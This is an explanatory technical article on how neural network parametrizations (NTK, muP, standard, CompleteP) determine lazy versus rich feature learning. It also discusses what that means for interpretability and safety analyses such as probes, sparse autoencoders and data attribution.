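# How neural network parametrization (muP, NTK scaling) affects what safety analyses can see

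## What are parametrizations, and what do "lazy" and "rich" training mean?

A neural network's parametrization is the set of rules for choosing the size of its initial weights, its layer multipliers and its learning rates as the network grows. Engineers need these rules because settings that work for a small network can make a large one diverge or barely learn. The rules also affect how much training changes the network's internal representations. In lazy training, the representations of a very wide network stay almost exactly as they were at random initialization, yet the network still fits its data. In rich training, also called feature learning, the representations change substantially.

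The difference matters to AI safety because much safety research involves looking inside trained networks, for instance to find where a model represents a concept or which training examples led to a behavior. Researchers test many of their methods on small networks, but the models of most concern are large and may follow different scaling rules. Whether a finding from a small network also holds in a large one depends partly on whether the features in both arose in the same way.

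### A small network as an example

One of the simplest useful networks takes an input x, here a point in the plane, passes it to a layer of n units called neurons, and adds up their results. Neuron i holds a weight vector wᵢ and computes ReLU(wᵢ·x), which equals the inner product wᵢ·x where that is positive and zero elsewhere. The output is

f(x) = (α/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

where aᵢ is the output weight of neuron i and α is a constant that the experimenter picks. The number n is the width. Depth is the number of layers of weights, two in this case and far more in a language model. Initialization means drawing the starting values of all the wᵢ and aᵢ at random. Gradient descent then shifts every weight a little, over and over, in the direction that reduces the error (the loss), and the learning rate sets the size of the shift. The n numbers that the neurons produce for an input are its hidden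 activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those activations, often as a direction in their n-dimensional space.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) trained this network at width 200 to imitate a "teacher" network of the same form with only three neurons. With α = 0.1, the weight vectors grew and turned until they clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly moved, but the loss still fell. The experiment reproduces one from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which gave lazy training its name. Chizat and colleagues used 20 neurons and 15 data points, switched between the two behaviors by changing the variance of the starting weights, and reached a training loss near zero both ways. The final training loss alone would not distinguish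 the two networks, but inspecting their neurons would show the structure of the task in one and random directions in the other.

### Why a growing network needs scaling rules

Without the factor α/n, the network simply adds up its neurons. At initialization the terms have random signs and partly cancel, so a sum of n terms of size 1 typically has size about √n, or about 14 for 200 neurons and 141 for 20,000. To keep the sum near 1 at any width, practitioners usually draw each weight with variance 1/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs a neuron receives.

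This calculation no longer holds during training. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the activation that flows through it, so the changes correlate with the activations and their contributions stop canceling. According to Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, the effect of an update on the next layer is √n times larger than it would be if weights and activations were still independent, where n is the width. That is a factor of about 14 at width 200 and 141 at width 20,000. A learning rate that works for the narrow network can therefore make the wide one unstable, and a rate low enough to keep every layer stable can leave some layers barely changing. The first layer sums over the input coordinates, whose number stays the same as the network widens, whereas later layers sum over hidden units, whose number grows.

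Standard parametrization (SP) doesn't account for that difference. It initializes weights with variance 1/fan-in and uses one learning rate for all layers. The two main alternatives, the NTK parametrization and the maximal update parametrization (muP), come from theory and differ in how they scale weights, multipliers and learning rates with powers of the width. Under the NTK parametrization, a network of fixed depth behaves at infinite width like a linear model with fixed features. Under muP, the features of every layer change as much as they can while remaining stable, at any width.

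### Linearization and the neural tangent kernel

To see how a network can learn while its features stand still, write θ for all its weights together and θ₀ for their starting values. As long as the weights stay close to the start, a first-order expansion describes the output well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how strongly the output on x responds to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input. Training it amounts to linear regression with the entries of the gradient as the input features, which are fixed by the random initialization before training begins.

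Now take one training step on another input x′. With learning rate η, and with ℓ′ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x′, the step moves the weights by −η ℓ′ ∇f(x′; θ₀). Putting this into the expansion shows that the output on x changes by −η ℓ′ K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. Computed for all pairs of inputs, it forms a matrix that describes how a training step on any one input changes the output on any other. In the small network it works out as

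K(x, x′) = (α²/n²) · Σᵢ [ReLU(wᵢ·x) ReLU(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² (x·x′) 1ᵢ(x) 1ᵢ(x′)],

where 1ᵢ(x) equals 1 if neuron i is active on x and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the wᵢ. Both depend on where the wᵢ point. If the neurons turn, the kernel changes with them, and the kernel at the start no longer predicts what a later training step will do.

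In a finite network, the kernel starts out random and changes during training. Researchers can compute it from the actual weights at any moment, which gives the empirical NTK. Jacot and colleagues proved that under their scaling, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to one that depends only on the depth, the type of neuron and the variance of the initial weights, and that stays constant throughout training. The network can still learn because, although each activation changes less as width grows, there are more activations, and Jacot and colleagues show that the combined effect of these changes stays significant.

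### Lazy training

Every smooth model follows its linearization at the start of training. Chizat and colleagues define lazy training as the case in which the model stays close to its linearization until training stops. They trace it to the scale of the output, and width matters only through its effect on that scale. If the output is multiplied by a large factor α, changing it by 1 takes a weight movement of only about 1/α. The first term that the linearization omits is quadratic in this movement and is also multiplied by α, so its size is roughly α × (1/α)² = 1/α. The linear approximation therefore improves as α grows.

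Chizat and colleagues proved a version of this for essentially any differentiable model whose output starts at zero, with the loss divided by α² so that training runs at a comparable speed. Over a fixed stretch of training, both the distance the weights travel and the gap between the true and linearized outputs shrink in proportion to 1/α. The proof does not require a large network. Wide networks often end up lazy because common scaling choices raise the multiplier without anyone intending it. For example, dividing the sum of neurons by √n instead of n is equivalent to setting α = √n in the small network.

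Lazy training can make a network perform worse. Chizat and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by comparing ordinary training of two widened image-recognition networks with lazy training at α = 10⁷.

| Network | Ordinary training, test accuracy | Lazy training, test accuracy | Lazy training, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
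| ResNet, widened | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

The last column needs careful reading because the lazy networks did not even fit their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to badly conditioned linear problems, in which learning is extremely slow along some directions. The gap therefore overstates how much fixed features alone reduce accuracy. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4% and a method built on random features that reached 84.2%, both still below the ordinary networks.

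### Rich training and the ground in between

In rich training the expansion fails because the features change. Once the weight vectors in the small network turn toward the teacher's directions, different neurons respond to a given input, the gradients change, and the kernel changes too. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines learning as lazy when the NTK is constant and rich when it is not.

Read literally, that would make every finite network rich, since a finite network's kernel always changes at least slightly during training. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, gives a more useful measure. For a wide three-layer linear network, he shows that the largest term the linear description leaves out scales as the square of the relative change in the hidden activations. Ignoring constants, a 1% change in the activations gives an error of about one part in 10,000, and a 50% change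 gives an error of about a quarter. Behavior changes smoothly between lazy and rich at finite width, and a sharp boundary appears only at infinite width.

The transition from lazy to rich training can be smooth but uneven. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports experiments with a single parameter, γ₀, that moves a network from one regime to the other. Below a certain range of γ₀, the features changed very little whatever its value, and above that range the amount they changed rose steeply. Other choices also affect where a network falls between the two regimes. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the overall size of the starting weights controls the transition ("kernel" is its word for lazy). *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to later work in which the relative sizes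 of different layers' weights matter as well. The name of a parametrization therefore doesn't determine which regime a particular finite network is in, and finding out requires measuring how much its features or its kernel changed during training.

Rich and lazy networks can have very different internal representations. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes both kinds trained on XOR, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, with one region of the inputs held out. Only the rich networks gave correct answers in that region. They had learned low-dimensional representations that ignored irrelevant inputs, while the lazy ones had scattered the inputs in random, nearly perpendicular directions. Microsoft Research gives a language example using Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word. In the infinite-width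 muP limit, the vectors for American cities and those for American states formed separate groups, but in the NTK limit their arrangement was essentially random.

Rich training does not always improve performance. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) includes a case in which rich dynamics impaired a four-layer network's performance on a version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Rich dynamics favor certain solutions, which may or may not suit a given task. There is also some dispute about whether lazy networks learn features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) offers a definition under which features exist in the lazy regime and change during training. According to Simon and colleagues, everyone agrees that feature learning requires at least that the hidden activations on a given input change from their initial values. That condition is the relevant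 one for anyone who inspects activations.

### What the analyses take for granted

Several kinds of analysis depend on how features arose. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property such as a word's grammatical role from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. SAEs are motivated by superposition, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the hypothesis that models encode more features than their activations have dimensions, so that the features' directions must overlap. Data attribution tries to find the training examples most responsible for a given behavior. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss is around a trained network's weights, roughly how much the weights can change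 without raising the loss, and researchers use it to detect stages of training. Fine-tuning experiments train a finished model further on a small new data set and record what changes.

Each of these relies on an assumption about training. Researchers who interpret a probe or an SAE usually assume that training produced the structure it picks up, but most of the directions in a lazy network are random. The assumption is unsafe because SAEs yield plausible interpretations even on networks with random weights, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. Many data-attribution methods rely on a linearization, estimating an example's influence from gradients at one setting of the weights. Researchers who study stages of training assume that internal structure forms over time. Conclusions from fine-tuning depend on whether it moves the original model's features.

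The evidence behind these methods comes largely from small models. Most circuit analysis, which tries to trace a behavior to particular components, studies a single model and often a single checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues observe that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium. Barez and colleagues report that researchers mainly test SAEs on models of one to two billion parameters before scaling up. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model extends to another, and that progress will come from mapping models' design properties to the mechanisms that emerge in them.

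Parametrization is one such design property, and researchers running small experiments often use whatever their software provides. The default initialization in most deep learning frameworks falls outside Karkada's scale, which runs from NTK to muP. He predicts that this default makes training unstable once a network is wide enough, but in his CIFAR-10 test he had to raise the learning rate tenfold to see this at practical widths. He takes the stability at moderate settings as a sign that standard networks may train much as muP networks do. If so, a small default network may well learn features, but stable training at that size does not show that the same settings would be stable at a much greater width.

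## How do scaling rules decide whether a network learns features?

In lazy training, many tiny changes in the neurons add up to a useful change in the output, whereas in rich training individual neurons change substantially. Scaling rules determine which happens as the network widens, because they set how much each neuron contributes to the output and how much a training step changes it.

### One training step in a two-layer network

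Take the earlier two-layer network and write m for its multiplier α/n:

f(x) = m · Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x).

The aᵢ, the wᵢ and the input all have size about 1 at the start. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the hidden weights of each active neuron by

Δwᵢ = −η ℓ′ m aᵢ x,

where the loss derivative ℓ′ is also about 1. Each hidden weight therefore moves by about ηm, and the movement of neuron i changes the output by −η ℓ′ m² aᵢ² ‖x‖². Because aᵢ appears squared, all the neurons shift the output in the same direction. Together they change it by about ηm²n. The step on the output weights adds a change of the same size.

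For the output to change by about 1 per step at any width, the learning rate has to be about 1/(m²n). Each hidden weight then moves by 1/(mn), so a smaller multiplier means more movement inside the network for the same change in the output. Ignoring constant factors, two common choices give these sizes:

| Rule | Width n | Output at the start | Change in output | Move of each hidden weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
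| m = 1/√n, η = 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| m = 1/√n, η = 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| m = 1/n, η = n | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| m = 1/n, η = n | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The NTK parametrization multiplies a two-layer network's output by 1/√n, where n is the width. The hidden weights then move less, relative to their size, as the width grows, so training becomes lazy. The mean-field parametrization uses the multiplier 1/n and is equivalent to muP for two layers. With a multiplier smaller than 1/n, the hidden weights would move by more than their own size, and the excess would grow with width. The multiplier 1/n therefore gives the largest stable update, which is why muP is called the "maximal update" parametrization.

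Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, use the same comparison to show what a lazy network loses. They track the feature kernel, which is the inner product of the hidden activations on two inputs, divided by n. In the NTK limit, this kernel does not change during training. If someone then replaces the output layer with a new linear classifier fitted to the frozen activations, the result depends only on the feature kernel, so an untrained network would work equally well. For the same reason, a linear probe would recover no more information from a trained network in this limit than from a random one. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining is also useless in this limit if someone attaches a new output layer and fine-tunes the whole network.

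### The abc-parametrization

Deeper networks have more multipliers, starting variances and learning rates to choose. Yang and Hu write them all as powers of the width. For each layer l:

- The weight matrix is Wˡ = n^(−aₗ) wˡ, where wˡ holds the numbers that training adjusts.
- The entries of wˡ start with variance n^(−2bₗ).
- The learning rate is η n^(−c), with the same c for every layer.

The abc-parametrization is named after these exponents. Adding a number θ to every aₗ while subtracting θ from every bₗ and 2θ from c does not change the training run, so papers with different formulas may describe identical training runs.

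Yang and Hu call a parametrization stable if the activations start at about size 1 and neither the activations nor the outputs grow without bound as the network widens. They call it trivial if training does not change the output at infinite width. In their Dynamical Dichotomy theorem, they prove that every stable, nontrivial parametrization either changes the activations of the last hidden layer at infinite width or reduces training to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. This rules out, for example, an infinitely wide network whose training follows a second-order expansion around its starting weights.

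A two-layer linear network that trains only its first layer both learns features and stays in the kernel regime, so the result is not true by definition. The theorem excludes this case by assuming a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation. It also assumes that depth and the number of training steps stay fixed as width grows, whereas some theories describe finite networks by expanding in the ratio of depth to width. A corollary is that every parametrization that learns features in the infinite-width limit must have a starting output of zero in that limit. In the table above, the starting output falls from 0.1 at width 100 to 0.01 at width 10,000.

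Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, list the rules layer by layer in an equivalent form without multipliers. For plain gradient descent, the starting variance and the learning rate scale with these powers of the width:

| Layer | SP: variance | SP: learning rate | NTK: variance | NTK: learning rate | muP: variance | muP: learning rate |
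|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | n⁰ | n⁻¹ | n⁰ | n⁰ | n⁰ | n¹ |
| Hidden | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ | n⁰ |
| Output | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ | n⁻¹ | n⁻² | n⁻¹ |

The standard parametrization (SP) and the NTK parametrization start from the same weights and differ only in the learning rate of the input layer. Under muP, the output layer starts with much smaller weights, and the layers before it learn much faster.

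The SP columns show a learning rate of 1/n because a constant rate fails in a wide network. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives a linear example, f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢx, in which the uᵢ start at size 1 and the vᵢ at size 1/√n. One step at learning rate 1 adds a multiple of uᵢ to each vᵢ. The output then contains a multiple of Σᵢ uᵢ², which is about 100 at width 100 and about 10,000 at width 10,000. A rate of 1/n prevents this growth, but Yang and Hu show that it also puts SP in the kernel class. They stress that this result holds in the infinite-width limit and does not contradict the feature learning seen in SP networks of finite width.

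Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with three-layer networks of increasing width. Under SP the first layer's features stayed close to their starting values, and only muP kept the relative change stable as the width grew. They also tried a deep version of the mean-field rule that divides by n in every layer after the first. Features in these networks changed but collapsed toward fewer dimensions as the width grew, while those in the muP networks stayed diverse. A large change in activations is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned rich features.

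The table is different for Adam, which most language model developers use in some variant. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient. In a neuron with n inputs, these changes align with the incoming activations and add up, so the neuron's output changes by roughly n times the learning rate. According to *Tensor Programs V*, muP with Adam therefore needs a learning rate proportional to 1/n in the hidden and output layers and a constant one in the input layer. The starting variances don't change. In transformers, muP also divides the attention scores, which are inner products of d-dimensional vectors, by d instead of the usual √d, because training makes those vectors correlate.

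### The output scale as a dial

Karkada derives a continuous range between the NTK and muP regimes for his three-layer linear network. He requires that each step change the output by about 1, that each layer's change help reduce the loss, and that every layer's weight update have a non-negligible effect on the next activations. He also fixes the hidden activations at about size 1, which leaves only the size of their change free. At width n, this change is n^(r−1/2) relative to the activations, where the richness r runs from 0 (NTK) to 1/2 (muP). At width 10,000, the relative change is about 1% for r = 0, 10% for r = 1/4 and 100% for r = 1/2. For every r below 1/2, it shrinks to zero as the width goes to infinity, so the limit has only two classes.

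An experimenter can set r by dividing the output of an NTK network by γ = n^r and multiplying its learning rate by γ². Setting γ = √n turns the first rule of the two-layer example into the second. In Karkada's tests on a convolutional network, training diverged or converged very slowly when r was outside the range, and the problem grew with width.

If γ stays fixed as the width n grows, training becomes less rich. For example, γ = 10 equals √n at width 100 and gives the richest training, but the relative change in the activations falls to 10% at width 10,000 and to 1% at width 1,000,000. Karkada points out that richness varied with width in this way in some earlier experiments. A researcher who compares the internals of small and large networks at a fixed output scale may therefore attribute to size a difference that comes from the training regime. Setting γ = γ₀√n keeps the richness constant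 across widths, and the constant γ₀ then controls how rich the training is.

### The spectral condition and the coordinate check

The original derivation of muP used a demanding technique called Tensor Programs. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives the same rules from elementary linear algebra. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The condition is that every weight matrix and every update to it should have a spectral norm of about √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-in and fan-out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer.

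This follows from the lengths of the activation vectors. A vector of n activations of size 1 has length √n, so a layer that turns fan-in activations of size 1 into fan-out activations of size 1 has to stretch their vector by √(fan-out/fan-in). A weight update has to stretch the vector by the same factor to change each output by about 1. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch any vector, so the argument holds only if the activations are stretched by close to that maximum. Updates do this because the gradient from a single example is the outer product of the error signal at the layer's output and the incoming activations. Those activations lie in the direction the gradient stretches most, so it stretches them by its full spectral norm. A random starting matrix stretches a typical vector by an amount comparable to its spectral norm, provided that fan-out is at least as large as fan-in.

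How far the weights move can therefore be a poor guide to whether training is rich or lazy. In a hidden layer with n = 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the starting weights have size about 1/√n, or 0.01. A single-example update with spectral norm 1 changes the activations by about their own size but moves a typical weight by only 1/n, or 0.0001. Someone who measured only the weights would find a 1% change and could mistake rich training for lazy training.

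Since the condition applies to the update itself, it works for any optimizer. Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) used it in *Extending μP* to derive rules for AdamW, Muon and four others. Muon replaces each update with a matrix that stretches every direction it acts on by the same factor (Yi, 2026, *MuCon*). In the version that Gupta and colleagues study, the update already has the right spectral norm, so the hidden layers' learning rate need not change with width. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, study a variant called Muon-Kimi, which developers have used for models of up to a trillion parameters. It multiplies the update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, so for a square matrix the learning rate must fall as 1/√n. Applying one version's rule to the other would make wide networks either unstable or increasingly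 lazy.

In their derivation, Gupta and colleagues assume that the batch size (the number of examples per step) stays fixed as the network widens, but the most efficient batch size usually grows with the model.

A coordinate check tests whether a program implements the scaling rules correctly. The programmer builds the network at several widths, trains each copy for a few steps, and plots the typical size of the entries in each layer's activations against width. If muP is implemented correctly, the lines are roughly flat. A line that rises with width means the activations may explode in wider networks, and one that falls toward zero means the layer's signal is vanishing. Gupta and colleagues show such plots for the word embeddings and outputs of Llama 2 models trained with an optimizer called Sophia.

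The plot has to include the change in activations since initialization to separate lazy from rich training. In the two-layer example, the activations have size 1 at every width under both rules, so only their change, which falls from 0.1 to 0.01 under the first rule, identifies the NTK network. Measuring this change takes little compute, and reporting it in research on model internals would show readers how far the features moved, though not what they represent.

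### Hyperparameter transfer

The main practical use of muP is hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* explains the idea with a sum of n random numbers multiplied by a constant c. The value of c that minimizes a function of this product shrinks as n grows, because the sum grows like √n. But if c is written as k/√n, the best k approaches a fixed value, so a k found at n = 100 also works at n = 10,000. By the same logic, the best base learning rate stays the same as the model grows if the parametrization scales everything else correctly.

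In a test on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for an SP network shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Under muP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* also reports transferring settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter language model to one with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as pretraining. The method covers learning rates, starting variances and multipliers, but not regularization settings such as dropout and weight decay.

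SP with a learning rate of 1/n also has a well-defined infinite-width limit, but that limit is lazy, so settings that suit a small, feature-learning network do not suit it. At any single width, though, muP and SP can coincide. Implementations usually express muP's factors relative to a base width, where the network is identical to an SP network, and the two differ only at other widths. A parametrization is therefore a property of a family of networks, and a paper that studies one small model may not have to choose between muP and SP.

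### Depth

The rules so far hold depth fixed, but developers make large models deeper as well as wider. A transformer consists of blocks that each add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. With L blocks, and a multiplier that shrinks with depth, the stream after each block is

hˡ⁺¹ = hˡ + L^(−α) F(hˡ),

where F stands for the computation in the block and the exponent α has no connection with the output multiplier of the same name in lazy training. At initialization the blocks' outputs are roughly independent, so their sum has size √L · L^(−α). It stays bounded only if α is at least 1/2.

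In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue for α = 1/2. When each block contains a single weight matrix, this choice maximizes both feature learning and what they call feature diversity. With a larger α, neighboring layers produce nearly the same output. For blocks with two or more matrices, as in transformers, they conclude that no exponent lets hyperparameters transfer across depth.

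Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, reach a different conclusion, based on how the matrices within a block interact. Suppose a block adds L^(−α) W₂W₁h to the stream. For all L blocks together to change the stream by about 1, each should contribute about 1/L, which requires each matrix to change by about L^(α−1). The block's contribution then has a first-order part, in which only one matrix has changed, and a second-order part, in which both have:

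- First order: L^(−α) · L^(α−1) = L^(−1)
- Second order: L^(−α) · L^(2(α−1)) = L^(α−2)

The second-order part is L^(α−1) times the size of the first-order part. With α = 1/2, this ratio is 0.5 for 4 blocks and 0.1 for 100. With α = 1, it is 1 at any depth. The block's linearization gives exactly the first-order part, so any α below 1 makes the blocks of a very deep network lazy, even if muP scales the width correctly.

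This is narrower than the laziness of the NTK limit. The residual stream still changes by about 1, because L contributions of size 1/L add up, so a probe could find features that training had altered. Only the interaction between changes to different matrices in the same block fades.

Dey and colleagues call the choice α = 1 CompleteP, and add matching rules for weight decay and other optimizer settings. They trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each and found that only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and starting variance the same across depths. They then trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the loss on held-out text for the best shape and for the deepest one:

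| Shape | muP | α = 1/2 | CompleteP | Compute saved by CompleteP relative to muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

Average accuracy on downstream tasks also improved, from 54.3% under muP to 55.2% under CompleteP for the best shape and from 52.0% to 54.3% for the deepest. The compute savings are less certain than the losses because they depend on a scaling curve fitted to three points.

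The experiments support α = 1 as a training rule more firmly than they support the laziness explanation. Dey and colleagues present that explanation as a heuristic, and they measured how the network approaches linearity only in a toy network of width 1. They attribute ordinary muP's worse results to settings that no longer suit a deep network. The settings for α = 1/2 did not transfer either, so poor tuning may also explain part of its worse results.

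Zheng and colleagues derive the same rule by extending the spectral condition to depth. Blocks with one matrix allow any multiplier up to about 1/√L, which includes the choice in *Tensor Programs VI*. Blocks with two or more matrices need 1/L, because the second-order part must scale the same way as the first-order part. In their tests on GPT-2-style language models, the 1/L rule gave stable feature learning and settings that transferred across width and depth, while SP and the 1/√L rule often failed to.

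## Which regime are today's large language models trained in?

Theorems about infinitely wide networks do not determine which regime a language model is trained in, because the model has a finite width and trains for many thousands of steps. Published training recipes narrow the possibilities, and measurements on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters show how some of those recipes behave as width grows.

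### What developers publish

Cohere states in *Command A* (2025) that it used muP for Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters. It tuned most hyperparameters on much smaller models and transferred them to the large ones. Its scaling rule covered width but not depth, so the transfer assumed a fixed number of layers, and Cohere repeated the search for each model size.

The Falcon-H1 models combine muP with a lot of tuning by hand. According to *Learnable Multipliers* (2026), the 0.5-billion-parameter version has 35 extensively tuned muP multipliers and tuned multipliers for weight decay. Theory determines how a multiplier should change with width but not its value at the base width, so two models that both follow muP can differ in how fast each layer learns. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a simpler method for an earlier generation of Falcon models, which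 was to try a range of learning rates during warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, and keep the one with the lowest loss at the end of it. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports searching over 200 random settings on a 40-million-parameter model and reusing the results under muP for models of 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

The evidence for some better-known models is indirect. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, that the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a muP paper with OpenAI coauthors. Kosson and colleagues think some commercial models probably use similar scaling. The citation is weak evidence that GPT-4 used muP and almost no evidence about its successors.

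Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that standard parametrization is still the most common choice. They say developers usually retune its single learning rate at each scale, and they cite the open OLMo models as an example.

Since 2025, developers of several of the largest open-weight models have switched to Muon, an optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in every direction it acts on. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant called MuonClip. For the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) used Per-Head Muon, which optimizes each attention head separately. The K3 announcement does not mention how initialization or learning rates scale with width. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports Muon as the main optimizer throughout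 training. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon, and *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for GLM-5.

We cannot infer a model's parametrization from its use of Muon. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) showed that muP can be used to set the hyperparameters of a large language model trained with Muon. In hidden layers, the two can even do the same job, as in the version of Muon that Gupta and colleagues analyzed.

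OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the initialization, learning-rate scaling or optimizer of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell from public documents whether those models use muP, SP, Muon or something unpublished.

### Why wide SP networks still learn features

In the infinite-width theory, SP is lazy if the learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the width, and unstable if it falls more slowly. In practice, the best learning rates often fall only as about 1/√n, yet the networks train well. Haas and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the loss function.

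A language model outputs one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of probabilities and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, however large the logits become. Under squared error, the derivative is proportional to f − y, where f is the vector of outputs, so oversized outputs produce an oversized gradient, which makes the next outputs even larger.

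The sizes follow from the same kind of counting as in the two-layer example. Suppose the learning rate is n^(−α) and training uses plain gradient descent:

- **Logits.** Each output weight changes by about n^(−α). The n changes line up with the activations and add up, so the logits change by about n^(1−α).
- **Hidden layers.** The error signal reaches a hidden neuron through output weights of size 1/√n, so each hidden weight changes by about n^(−α−1/2). A neuron that sums over n inputs then changes its activation by about n^(1/2−α).
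- **First layer.** The weights change by the same amount, but a neuron sums over a fixed number of inputs, so its activation changes by only about n^(−1/2−α).

Ignoring constant factors, one training step gives these sizes:

| Learning rate | Width n | Logits | Change in hidden activations | Change in first-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1/n | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
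| 1/√n | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1/√n | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Haas and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy, values of α from 1/2 up to 1 produce "controlled divergence", in which the logits grow with width but the loss, gradients and hidden activations remain bounded. At α = 1/2, every hidden layer after the first learns features at any width. Below 1/2, the hidden activations also diverge. Under squared error, any α below 1 makes training unstable.

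They tested the predictions on fully connected networks up to width 16,384 and on GPT-style language models up to width 4,096, or 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the width, in deep fully connected networks and in language models, and the best learning rate stayed close to the largest stable one. With squared error, the rates in the fully connected networks fell roughly as n^(−1). In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a rate proportional to n^(−1/2), updates to the hidden layers had the same effect at every width, while the effect of updates to the first layer shrank as width grew.

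Adam normalizes the gradients, which changes the exponents. Hidden layers then learn at any width even if the learning rate falls as n^(−1), so an exponent that makes plain gradient descent lazy does not make Adam lazy. In the language models trained with Adam, the best learning rate fell roughly as n^(−1/2) when the normalization layers had trainable scale parameters and closer to n^(−1) when they did not. These parameters behave like an input layer, which needs a higher learning rate in wide networks. To work out how much an SP model's features moved, one therefore needs to know its optimizer and architecture as well as how its learning rate scaled.

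Experiments gave little support to two rival explanations for the large learning rates. The first is that weight updates gradually stop lining up with the activations, which would keep the outputs from growing. Haas and colleagues measured this alignment over about 2,000 batches of transformer training and found that it depended little on width. The second is that an unstable start moves the network into a flatter region where large steps are safe, but a two-layer linear network trained under SP with squared error still required a rate of 1/n. A comparison of eight-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supports the role of the loss function. The choice between cross-entropy and squared error mattered much less under muP than under SP, as expected if the main advantage of cross-entropy is that it permits larger learning rates.

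Haas and colleagues suggest that the growing logits may partly explain why SP networks are overconfident, and that wide muP networks may be better calibrated. If so, a difference in confidence between the outputs of a small and a large model could come partly from the scaling rule. Haas and colleagues also point out that the NTK diverges when α = 1/2, so the fixed-kernel picture does not describe this limit.

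### How long muP's scaling lasts

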